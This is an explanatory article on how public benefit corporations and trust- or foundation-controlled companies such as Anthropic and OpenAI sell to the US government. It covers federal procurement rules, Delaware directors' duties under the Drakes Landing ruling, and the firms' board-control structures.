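# Mission-constrained companies as government suppliers

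## What is a mission-constrained company, and how do governments buy?

A mission-constrained company is a for-profit business legally tied to a purpose besides profit. The tie may come from its charter, its agreements with investors, or a trust or foundation that controls its board. These companies sell to governments under the same purchasing rules as other suppliers, usually without conflict. Conflicts arise when a government wants something that the company thinks its purpose rules out.

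A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic made the question urgent in 2026. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) asked for the right to use Anthropic's AI models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic, which has a public mission in its charter, refused. In October, Anthropic also filed to sell shares to the public. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), this will test the company's mission by adding new pressure for profits.

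### The ordinary corporation and its constrained relatives

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, which picks the chief executive and oversees the business. Stockholders can also remove directors and sue them, and companies often pay directors partly in stock. Anthropic pointed out in a 2023 account of its own governance that only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, so all the main mechanisms push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Lawyers often make a stronger claim. The law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, for example, describes a traditional duty to maximise stockholder value. How far the law obliges directors to do that has long been disputed. Anthropic's weaker claim is safer because stockholders have the power to remove directors on either view.

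Benefit corporation status is a legal status that a company adds to its ordinary corporate form by amending its charter, and it changes what directors must consider. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, according to *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) by B Lab, the nonprofit that devised the status. McGraw Hill's *The Benefit Corporation Movement at 20* (2026), citing B Lab's figures, counts such laws in 51 jurisdictions.

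Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, uses the name public benefit corporation, or PBC. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' returns and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Almost anything can qualify as a benefit, because the definition covers any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Its examples range from artistic to technological effects.

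Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the benefit in the company's charter as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That wording doesn't mention armies, governments or any other customers, which leaves much to the directors' judgment.

In New York and California, unlike in Delaware, "public benefit corporation" can mean a different kind of body, such as a nonprofit. Many states also follow a model law with stricter disclosure rules than Delaware's. It requires a company to publish a report every year and measure itself against an independent standard. A Delaware PBC has to report only to its stockholders, only every two years, and may choose its own standard.

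A capped-profit company limits how much its investors can earn. The limit is set in the company's agreements with investors, not by a special statute. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up such a company in 2019 under the control of its nonprofit parent. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high has little effect on everyday commercial incentives, because it limits returns only if the company becomes enormously valuable. OpenAI gave up the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when its for-profit arm became a PBC under a foundation's control.

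Control by a trust or foundation changes who picks the directors. At the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, for example, a foundation holds most of the votes but a minority of the shares. Anthropic, a PBC, has added a version of this control through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a purpose trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that trustees manage this kind of trust to achieve a purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. The trust's special shares carry no claim on profits but let it elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders will hold a bare majority of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic said it added the trust because PBC status lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to anyone who represents the public.

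### Status, certificate and policy

People regularly confuse benefit corporations with B Corps. B Corp is a private certification from B Lab, which compares it to an organic label on milk. To earn it, a company must pass an assessment of how it treats workers, suppliers, its community and the environment, and it must later recertify. Benefit corporation is a legal status that requires no such assessment. The company reports on its own performance, and Delaware makes outside certification optional.

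The two are easily confused because the certificate also requires a legal commitment. In a state with a benefit-corporation law, an ordinary corporation has to become a benefit corporation before B Lab will certify it. But benefit corporations don't have to seek certification, and a cooperative or limited liability company can be a B Corp without being a corporation. A purchasing official who sees the B Corp mark on a bid learns something about the bidder's labour and environmental practices but very little about which contracts it would turn down.

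A voluntary ethics policy is weaker than either, because management writes it and can change it without asking stockholders, trustees or a certifier. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in February 2025. Such a policy binds a customer only once the company puts it into a contract as a usage policy, meaning terms that restrict what the customer may do with the product. After that, the company cannot tighten the limits for that customer, or the customer loosen them, without the other's agreement.

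A company's legal form does not determine its usage policy. Both PBCs and ordinary corporations can sell with many restrictions on use or with none.

### One purchase from start to finish

US federal agencies buy under a rulebook called the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR. It is now undergoing what George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) calls its most comprehensive rewrite in over 40 years. The FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, issued temporary replacement text in fiscal year 2025 and has since been putting permanent rules out for public comment. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers a batch that includes the part on commercial products. Agencies are already using the new text before it is final. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal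 Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* instructed its contracting officers to use the new commercial part from 1 February 2026.

Suppose an agency wants software that summarises maintenance reports, and expects to pay $6 million.

According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, agencies must still research the market before they draft new requirements or solicit larger purchases. Under Part 12 of the rewritten rules, *FAR Overhaul*, an agency must buy a commercial product when it finds one that meets its needs. If an existing government-wide contract offers suitable software, the agency must buy it through that contract.

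Failing that, the agency posts a request for quotations on the government's central procurement website. The request sets out what the agency needs, which clauses will apply and how it will choose a supplier. Officials then compare the quotations, usually on capability, price and past performance. They have wide discretion over how they do this and don't have to score the quotations. For purchases above $9 million, they normally ask for full proposals under more formal procedures.

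Before the award, the contracting officer (the official with authority to sign) must decide that the chosen supplier is "responsible". Part 9 of *FAR Overhaul* lists the tests:

- enough money, or the ability to get it
- the ability to meet the schedule
- a satisfactory record of performance
- a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics
- the necessary organisation and skills
- the necessary equipment and facilities
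- legal eligibility for the award

The supplier has to show that it meets the listed criteria, and the officer must reject it unless this is clear. A company's purpose is not one of the criteria, but it could matter indirectly if limits on the product's use made the officer doubt that the supplier would fulfill the contract.

In a purchase of this size, the legal offer is the government's purchase order, not the supplier's quotation. A contract exists only once the supplier accepts the order in writing or does a substantial part of the work. Until then the agency may withdraw the order and the supplier may decline it, so a company with scruples can back out more easily at this point than later.

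*Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023) is a standard clause that supplies most of a contract's terms. It requires both parties to agree to changes in writing. If they dispute a claim, the supplier must keep performing until they resolve it. The supplier's software licence becomes an addendum to the contract. Where documents conflict, the licence ranks below the schedule of what the agency is buying and the paragraphs on legal compliance, but above much of the rest of the clause. Some licence terms are void even if both parties signed them. For example, a promise that the government will cover the supplier's losses is void where it would break the law against committing money that Congress has not provided.

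The agency may never deal with the software's maker. It might hire a prime contractor, the company that contracts directly with the government, to deliver a whole maintenance system, and the prime contractor might buy the summarising software from a subcontractor. Part 12 encourages this, since agencies must require prime contractors to use commercial components as far as practicable. The prime contractor generally checks the subcontractor's fitness, though the contracting officer may do it instead. The subcontractor's contract is with the company above it in the chain, and when a non-commercial prime contract ends early, Part 49 of *FAR Overhaul* gives subcontractors no direct contract rights against the government. A software maker working as a subcontractor has to rely on the prime contractor to pass on its usage policy and uphold it.

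Most contracts run to the end of their term, but the government can end one early for its own convenience, even if neither side is at fault. It then pays a share of the price proportional to the work done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. If the agency stopped the $6 million contract with a third of the work complete, the supplier would get $2 million plus those charges. The standard clause does not give the supplier an equivalent right to end the contract early.

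Termination for cause, which follows a default by the supplier, is harsher. Unless the problem is late delivery, the officer must first send the supplier a notice and give it a chance to fix the problem. The government owes nothing for work it has not accepted, and the officer reports the termination to a database that other agencies check before awarding contracts. If the government was wrong about the default, the termination is treated as a termination for convenience.

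### Buying a licence or paying for a build

The agency spent the $6 million on an existing product. It could instead have paid a company to write the software from scratch, but the deal would have been different.

When an agency buys a commercial product, *FAR Overhaul* limits the government to the rights in the licence that the seller customarily offers the public. Agencies generally cannot demand technical information that other customers do not get. Officials presume that the seller developed the product with its own money. They pay a fixed price where they can, and they cannot agree to reimburse the seller's costs.

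All this applies only if the licence is consistent with federal law and otherwise satisfies the government's needs. Arguments over usage policies tend to begin with the second condition, because the agency decides what its needs are. If it concludes that it needs the software for a use the licence forbids, the usual licence no longer satisfies those needs, and the two sides have to negotiate or part ways.

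When the government commissions a new product, it takes on more of the financial risk and expects more control in return. Nobody can reliably price software that hasn't been designed yet, so the government may agree to reimburse the developer's costs and pay a fee on top. Pentagon contracts normally give the government unlimited rights in software that a company writes entirely at public expense, which leaves the developer little say over later uses. If the government ends such a contract early, it can also order the company to hand over property in which the government has an interest.

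A contract can mix the two. A company might license an existing AI model and also take public money to adapt it for a classified network. The government may then get different rights to the model and to the adaptation.

### Where a mission and a purchase can collide

Governments and mission-constrained suppliers may disagree over who controls the supplier, how the government pays it, and how the customer may use its product. An agency that depends on the summarising software may dislike that trustees with no stake in the sale can replace the supplier's board. Officials negotiating a fee for commissioned work may assume that profit will motivate the supplier, even though its investors have agreed to cap their returns or its directors also consider other goals. If the licence forbids using the software to choose military targets, the agency may respond that the use is lawful and that the choice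 of target is not the supplier's concern.

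## Does the law require such a company to refuse, or to accept, a government contract?

Delaware corporate law requires neither. A PBC's directors may sign or turn down a contract that gives the government free use of the company's product. A court will almost never second-guess their decision if they looked into it properly and had no personal stake in it. Directors of an ordinary corporation have nearly the same freedom, though they have to justify a refusal differently. A company that wants a firmer rule has to write one into its charter.

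### What the statute requires of directors

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's charter to name a public benefit and to state in its heading that the company is a PBC. It also says that a PBC is meant to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". Apart from the PBC rules, the company follows the same corporate law as any other.

Section 365(a) requires balancing stockholders' returns, the interests of the people materially affected and the stated benefit, but it sets no weights or order of priority. It also does not define "materially affected". With a military contract, that group could include the soldiers who use the product, civilians near a strike and the company's own engineers, and they are unlikely to want the same thing.

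Under the safe harbour in Section 365(b), the law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested (made without a personal conflict) and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet, because a decision passes even if most sensible people would reject it, as long as one of them might have made it.

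Section 365(c) gives directors two further protections. First, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Without that rule, directors paid in stock might have a conflict whenever they weighed profit against the mission. Second, if there is no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether directors must pay damages or whether the company may cover their legal costs. A charter can remove this second protection. Companies had to opt in to it until 2020, when the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* made it the default.

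### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and Section 367 requires them to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

Stockholders in a private PBC worth $50 billion would need to hold $1 billion of its stock between them before they could sue. If the company were listed on a stock market, they would need only $2 million. Anthropic's planned share sale would therefore make it much easier for stockholders to sue its directors for giving too much or too little weight to the mission.

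The public the company means to serve cannot sue under this law. Section 365(b) provides that directors owe no duty to anyone merely for having an interest in the stated benefit or being affected by the company's conduct. A family whose house the company's software mistook for a weapons depot might have a claim, but only under some other law. A charity that shares the company's mission cannot sue on that basis either. It could buy $2 million of stock in a listed PBC and sue as a stockholder, but the safe harbour would protect the directors against that suit too.

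There is a practical reason to bar the public from suing. Almost any decision about a military contract will harm somebody's interests, so if everyone affected could sue, directors would face a lawsuit whatever they decided. But this leaves enforcement to shareholders, whose financial returns compete with the mission. Anthropic's trust, which can replace directors without going to court, is one attempt to address this problem.

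### The vote to become a PBC, or stop being one

Stockholders can also change the company's legal form, and Delaware has made this much easier since it created the PBC in 2013.

| Rules from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class of stock, including non-voting stock | Two-thirds of each class, including non-voting stock |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock |
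| July 2020 | Simple majority | Simple majority |

The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 122*, the original act, also let investors who had not voted for the change ask a court to set a fair value for their shares and make the company buy them out. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the 2015 amendments ended this right at publicly traded companies and the 2020 amendments ended it at all other companies.

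Legislators mainly wanted to make it easier for companies to become PBCs, but they also made it easier to give up that status. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier* confirms that a simple majority is enough for either change. In 2013 a holder of just over a third of any class of stock could stop a company from giving up PBC status. Now it takes half the votes, unless the charter sets a higher threshold for approving the change, and some companies have since given up the status. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), the latest round of corporate law amendments, did not change the PBC rules.

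### The first ruling on PBC directors' duties

For 13 years lawyers advised the boards of public benefit corporations (PBCs) with almost no court decisions to go on. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, call it the first decision on the duties of a PBC's directors. The case concerned a rescue loan, not a government contract.

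The borrower was MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students to study in the United States. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) sets out the facts. MPower's existing loans required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise money by selling stock. On 30 January two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $20 million in return for the option to convert about $109 million of debt into stock. They already owned 25.5% of the company, and full conversion would take them to about 85%. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's 2021 funding round.

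The board approved the terms the next day but kept the right to look for something better. The two directors Tilden Park had chosen took no part in the vote. A committee of three independent directors then hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and invited rival bids. Holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a stockholder vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyers had also recommended. The committee approved the deal in March without a stockholder vote. The other stockholders' combined stake stood to fall from 74.5% to 15%, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), and the lenders gained the right to appoint most of the board. Investors with roughly 30% of the stock sued the committee for breach of duty and the lenders for assisting the breach.

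Their case relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision that requires directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price reasonably available for its stockholders. Both sides agreed that the MPower deal was a sale of control, so they were arguing about whether this duty is different for a PBC.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, the judge, held that it is. He distinguished how directors must behave from how closely a court should examine what they did, a distinction that earlier decisions had tended to blur. *Revlon* cannot apply to a PBC as a rule of behaviour, because directors cannot make price their overriding aim and also obey a statute that requires them to balance it against other interests. Courts might still use an altered form of *Revlon*, which Cook called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", to review whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness.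 He did not decide whether that test applies, because the safe harbour was enough to resolve the case.

The investors had to allege facts suggesting that the committee failed at least one of the safe harbour's three conditions. They conceded that its members were disinterested, and their only argument that the members were uninformed was that the search for other offers had been too thin. Cook replied that PBC directors must inform themselves about all three interests in the statute, so the investors had to allege an unreasonable failure on all three. A weak search for bidders concerns only the stockholders' financial interests. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the complaint used the words "public benefit" just once, to describe MPower's company type. Cook treated the sound judgment condition as a test for waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing for what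 it gives up, and MPower had received cash that it badly needed.

A broad reading of Cook's reasoning about "informed" decisions would leave very little of the balancing duty. Morrison Foerster observes that if a plaintiff has to show a failure on all three interests, directors might defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of them. A board could then study the price, never mention the mission, and be safe. That reading is probably too broad, because Cook was dealing with a complaint that ignored the mission entirely. The firm still advises boards to discuss all three interests and record that they did.

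Cook also left open how strict the "informed" condition is in a sale of control. Directors might fail it only through gross negligence, or it might require them to make reasonable efforts to inform themselves. He noted that section 365(c) does not make clear whether a conflict of interest counts only if it involves the directors who made the decision, or if it involves anyone on the board. Gibson Dunn cautions that he ruled on the complaint alone, before any evidence, and that an appeal is possible. The investors had also made damaging concessions and had not used their right to inspect the company's records before suing, so a better-prepared case could go differently.

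The ruling helps PBC directors, but it less clearly helps PBC missions. The safe harbour protected a decision that let two lenders choose most of the board. The directors they choose will have the same duty to balance competing interests as the old ones, and the same freedom to decide how to do it.

### A $200 million offer

Suppose a PBC sells software that identifies objects in satellite images. Its charter states its public benefit as improving public safety through reliable image analysis, and its usage policy bars customers from using the software to choose military targets. The Pentagon offers the company a $200 million contract, equal to a third of its yearly revenue, but the contract has an "any lawful use" clause that would let the government use the software for lawful targeting.

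If the board accepts, the directors have not agreed to help anyone break the law, which no board may do, because the clause covers only lawful uses. The stockholders gain revenue. The effect on other people is harder to judge, since more accurate images might save some civilians and the software's mistakes might kill others. The charter allows one director to believe that a well-equipped army makes the public safer and another to believe that the software is too unreliable for this work.

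To be safe, the board would want a record of how it reached its decision. It could ask its engineers how often the software misidentifies a building, ask its lawyers what current law allows the Pentagon to do with it, and find out whether the Pentagon would accept narrower terms. The minutes should cover the money, the people affected and the stated benefit. A director who also works for a prime contractor on the project should recuse themselves. After that, a stockholder who thought the contract betrayed the mission would almost certainly lose in court, and could not call the deal waste because the company is getting $200 million.

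Refusing the contract passes the same test. The stockholders lose a large sale, but the statute allows the board to decide that the risk to other people outweighs that loss. Waste is even harder to allege because the company has given nothing away. It still has its software and can assign its engineers to other customers.

A board that refuses should also ask whether the Pentagon would cancel the company's other contracts, and what the Pentagon would buy instead. If the likely replacement is a rival's less accurate software, refusing could leave civilians worse off, and directors who had never considered this would look poorly informed. The hardest case is a refusal that might bankrupt the company and so end the public benefit it produces. Even then, a board that had looked hard for other income would probably be protected. Sidley quotes the court's description of waste as an "extreme and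 rarely satisfied" standard.

The safe harbour has limits. A stockholder with a large enough stake would have a real case if the board approved the contract overnight without reading the clause, or if the deciding vote came from a director whose other business would earn a fee from the deal. Many charters, including MPower's, excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the overnight approval might lead to a court order against the contract but no damages. Delaware does not let a charter excuse disloyalty, so the director whose business earned the fee could have to pay damages.

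### The same offer to an ordinary corporation

If an ordinary Delaware corporation with the same product and usage policy received the offer, its directors would have to seek to maximise its long-term value for the stockholders. They could consider other people's interests only as a way to achieve that. The court gave this standard in *Drakes Landing*, as quoted by Greco and Guarnera (2026) in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. Vice Chancellor Lori Will likewise said that those interests "can be a means, but not an end" in *Back to Basics* (2026), a published speech.

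In practice, this doesn't force the board to accept the contract, because of the business judgment rule. A court presumes that directors have done their duty, and it will not replace their decision with its own unless there is reason to doubt that they were loyal, informed and acting in good faith. Will defends the rule by arguing that judges are not business people, and that directors would stop taking risks if they feared a lawsuit after every failed bet.

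So an ordinary company's board can easily accept the contract, and it can refuse if it has a business reason. Such reasons are easy to find. Engineers might resign over targeting work, civilian customers might leave, or a fatal error might ruin the product's reputation. The directors don't have to prove that any of this will happen.

A stockholder dispute at the Walt Disney Company shows how far the protection extends. In March 2022, after protests from its employees, Disney publicly opposed a Florida law restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. State politicians retaliated, and by early 2023 they had taken control of the special district through which Disney governed the land around its Florida resort. A stockholder asked to inspect Disney's records because he suspected that the directors had put their own politics first or had ignored the danger to the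 company.

Simeone needed only a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, and Will found in *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company* (2023) that he had none. The board had held a special meeting on the subject, and there was no sign of a conflict of interest or gross negligence. Disney's stance was a business decision, however it turned out. Gershanik, in *Disney's Victory in "Don't Say Gay" Corporate Records Dispute*, notes that the court accepted that looking after a company's workforce may be "rationally related" to building long-term value. The parallel with refusing a government contract is imperfect, because Disney made a public statement rather than turning down a sale. Still, the board had angered a government with power over Disney's business, and the court left the decision to the directors.

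The two boards can therefore make the same choice, but they can't always give the same reason for it. The PBC's directors may say that refusing will cost the stockholders money and that they think it is right anyway. If the ordinary corporation's directors said that, they would give a plaintiff the best evidence available. They have to believe, or at least be able to argue, that refusing will eventually benefit the stockholders.

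Will sees a danger in letting directors go further, because a board that can justify any decision by pointing to competing interests is accountable to no one. She was defending the ordinary corporation's focus on stockholders, but her criticism fits the PBC rather well. In the satellite software case, the duty meant to protect the public would support either answer to the Pentagon. But the business judgment rule gives an ordinary board almost as much discretion, and the PBC's directors at least don't need to present a moral objection as a commercial forecast.

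The legal form matters more when somebody tries to buy the company. Suppose the boards of an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation (PBC) both refuse the contract and later decide to sell. The highest bidder plans to sign with the Pentagon as soon as it takes over, while a lower bidder promises to keep the ban on targeting. The ordinary corporation's directors would have to pursue the higher price. After *Drakes Landing*, the PBC's directors could choose the lower bid. Morrison Foerster reports that some lawyers call this feature a "sweet pill", a play on the "poison pill" that companies use against hostile takeovers.

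### What a more specific charter would change

Charter purposes are usually too broad to settle whether a company must refuse or accept a government contract. Anthropic's, for example, could support sincere arguments both for and against arming a democratic government.

A narrower stated benefit would constrain the board a little more. If the satellite company's charter named its purpose as reducing civilian deaths in war, the directors could hardly claim to be informed without asking how the Pentagon would use the software. They would also find it harder to justify accepting the contract to their staff and investors. But the stated benefit would still be only one of the three interests they must balance, and they could still sign. Likewise, a company whose charter commits it to strengthening national defence would find it awkward to refuse the Pentagon, but the statute would not require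 it to accept.

A flat ban in the charter would have more force. Section 102(b)(1), reprinted in Delaware's 2020 act, lets a charter limit the powers of the corporation and its directors. If the satellite company's charter forbade it to license the software for choosing human targets, the directors would have no power to agree to the "any lawful use" clause, however carefully they had weighed it. The safe harbour would probably not help them if they signed, since it covers decisions about balancing and a flat ban leaves nothing to balance. For the same reason, a stockholder suing to enforce the ban might not need the 2% stake. Both points follow from the wording of the statute, and *Drakes Landing* did not test either.

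A prohibition could also help in negotiations, because the company could truthfully tell the Pentagon that its directors are not allowed to agree. But founders cannot foresee every use, and a ban written with air strikes in mind might also stop the company from helping to defend a city against an invading army. Directors who wanted to make an exception would first have to ask the stockholders to amend the charter.

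A simple majority of the stock could also repeal the ban, so founders who want it to last should use section 102(b)(4), which lets a charter require a larger vote. They could also opt out of section 365(c), so that neglecting the balancing duty could count as disloyalty and make directors liable for damages, although good candidates might then decline to join the board. None of these clauses would let the public sue. Stockholders would still have to bring the case, and whoever elects the directors could replace them without going to court.

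## Who controls a company run by a trust or a foundation, and who can overrule them?

Outside investors and employees own most of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they cannot choose a majority of either board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board. At Anthropic, a trust picks four of the seven directors, and the founders, voting as a group, normally pick the other three. Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. OpenAI's foundation answers mainly to two state attorneys general.

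### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI's cap of 100 times the sum invested applied only to its first outside investors, and OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Under the first cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap would not affect an investor whose share of the profits came to $300 million, but if the share came to $1.6 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $600 million.

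In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary stock, which has no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the change. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the stock price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

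Whether the Foundation gained from the exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the investors' caps add up to $1 trillion and the Foundation gets only what is left above them. If OpenAI pays out $1.2 trillion in total, the Foundation would get $200 billion under the cap, compared with $312 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, it would get $4 trillion under the cap, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake. The two amounts are equal when the total payout is about $1.35 trillion.

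This leaves out the warrant, which would narrow the gap at the high end, and future share issues, which would dilute the stake. But it is clear enough that the Foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes a very profitable conventional company, and much worse off if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, which is the outcome the cap was mainly meant to address.

### The Foundation's power and the attorneys general's conditions

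A 26% stake would not normally let anyone choose a company's board. The Foundation can do so because of special rights, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on. Attorneys general are the states' chief legal officers, and they supervise charities. They had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, and the recapitalisation changed what that charity owned. Both let it go ahead on conditions, of which these matter most for control:

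- The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can order changes to safety procedures. It can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and leave the stockholders' financial interests out of account.
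- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who sat only on its own board.
- The Foundation must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The condition on safety and security issues is stricter than anything in Delaware's PBC statute. An ordinary PBC's directors have a balancing duty, so they may always give some weight to profit, but OpenAI's directors may give it none on a safety or security issue. The condition's effect therefore depends heavily on who decides which issues count, and in daily business that is usually management. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's own rules an internal group assesses each model's risks, but chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's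 committee can then intervene.

Most of the people who would have to step in also run the company, since many of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the terms are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Both could raise concerns, but they would need colleagues who sit on both boards to act.

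OpenAI's investors have no vote on who sits on the Foundation's board, because the board chooses its own new members. Formal power over the Foundation lies with the attorneys general, who can go to court if it neglects its charitable purpose or breaks the terms. They can also agree to relax those terms. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to do so. Staff and investors have informal power, which they showed in 2023 when they helped bring Altman back within days of the board dismissing him.

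### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic already had its trust when it began preparing to sell shares to the public. It then added a second centre of power, a special class of stock for its founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the stock. The registration statement (S-1) of 26 October set out the full structure. An amended version followed about a week later, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says it added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety.

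Anthropic (2026) announced an offering price of $83 a share on 18 November, with the sale due to close two days later. The stock began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Stokel-Walker's account from that day describes the same division of power as the October filing. Anthropic's stockholders now need $2 million of stock to sue over the balancing duty, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price.

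| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
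| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the powers of Class T and Class F should not be added together as if they were shares of one vote. Class T's only power is to fill most of the board's seats. Class F decides nearly everything that stockholders vote on, but it has no say over the trust's seats.

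### Who elects the directors

The trust fills four of the seven board seats. It has places for five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. One place was empty in late October, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

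Stockholders don't vote on the trustees, so the arrangement depends heavily on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier told Stokel-Walker might preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

The other three seats go to a general stockholder vote, in which the founders' single share counts for 50.1%. Even if all Class A holders voted the other way, they would lose by 0.2 percentage points. The founders decide by majority among themselves how to cast that share, so *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven control it. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and only then can the public's votes affect the result. For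 example, a 70–30 result among Class A holders would become a 70–30 result overall.

The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares into a charitable fund and describes these as about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in all, so the founders together own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave the founders with around 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote.

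Class F lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve staggered three-year terms. An outsider who bought up the stock could then replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. Companies once widely used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers. Many large ones have since dropped them because they make boards less responsive to stockholders, which is the same reason Anthropic wants them.

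The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL notes that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on its nominating committee. The trust still makes the final choice for its four seats, but the founders have more influence over who sits on the board than the four-to-three split of seats suggests.

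### Who can change the trust's powers

Class T has no expiry date, so the trust will outlast the founders' control unless somebody changes it. The rules on who can change it have been the least clear part of Anthropic's structure since the company announced the trust in 2023. Anthropic described a failsafe at the time that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large the supermajority had to be.

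*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's description of the rules in force shortly before the share sale, reports that the company's charter contained no clause letting other stockholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own agreement as well as a supermajority of several other classes. Any power to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not made public.

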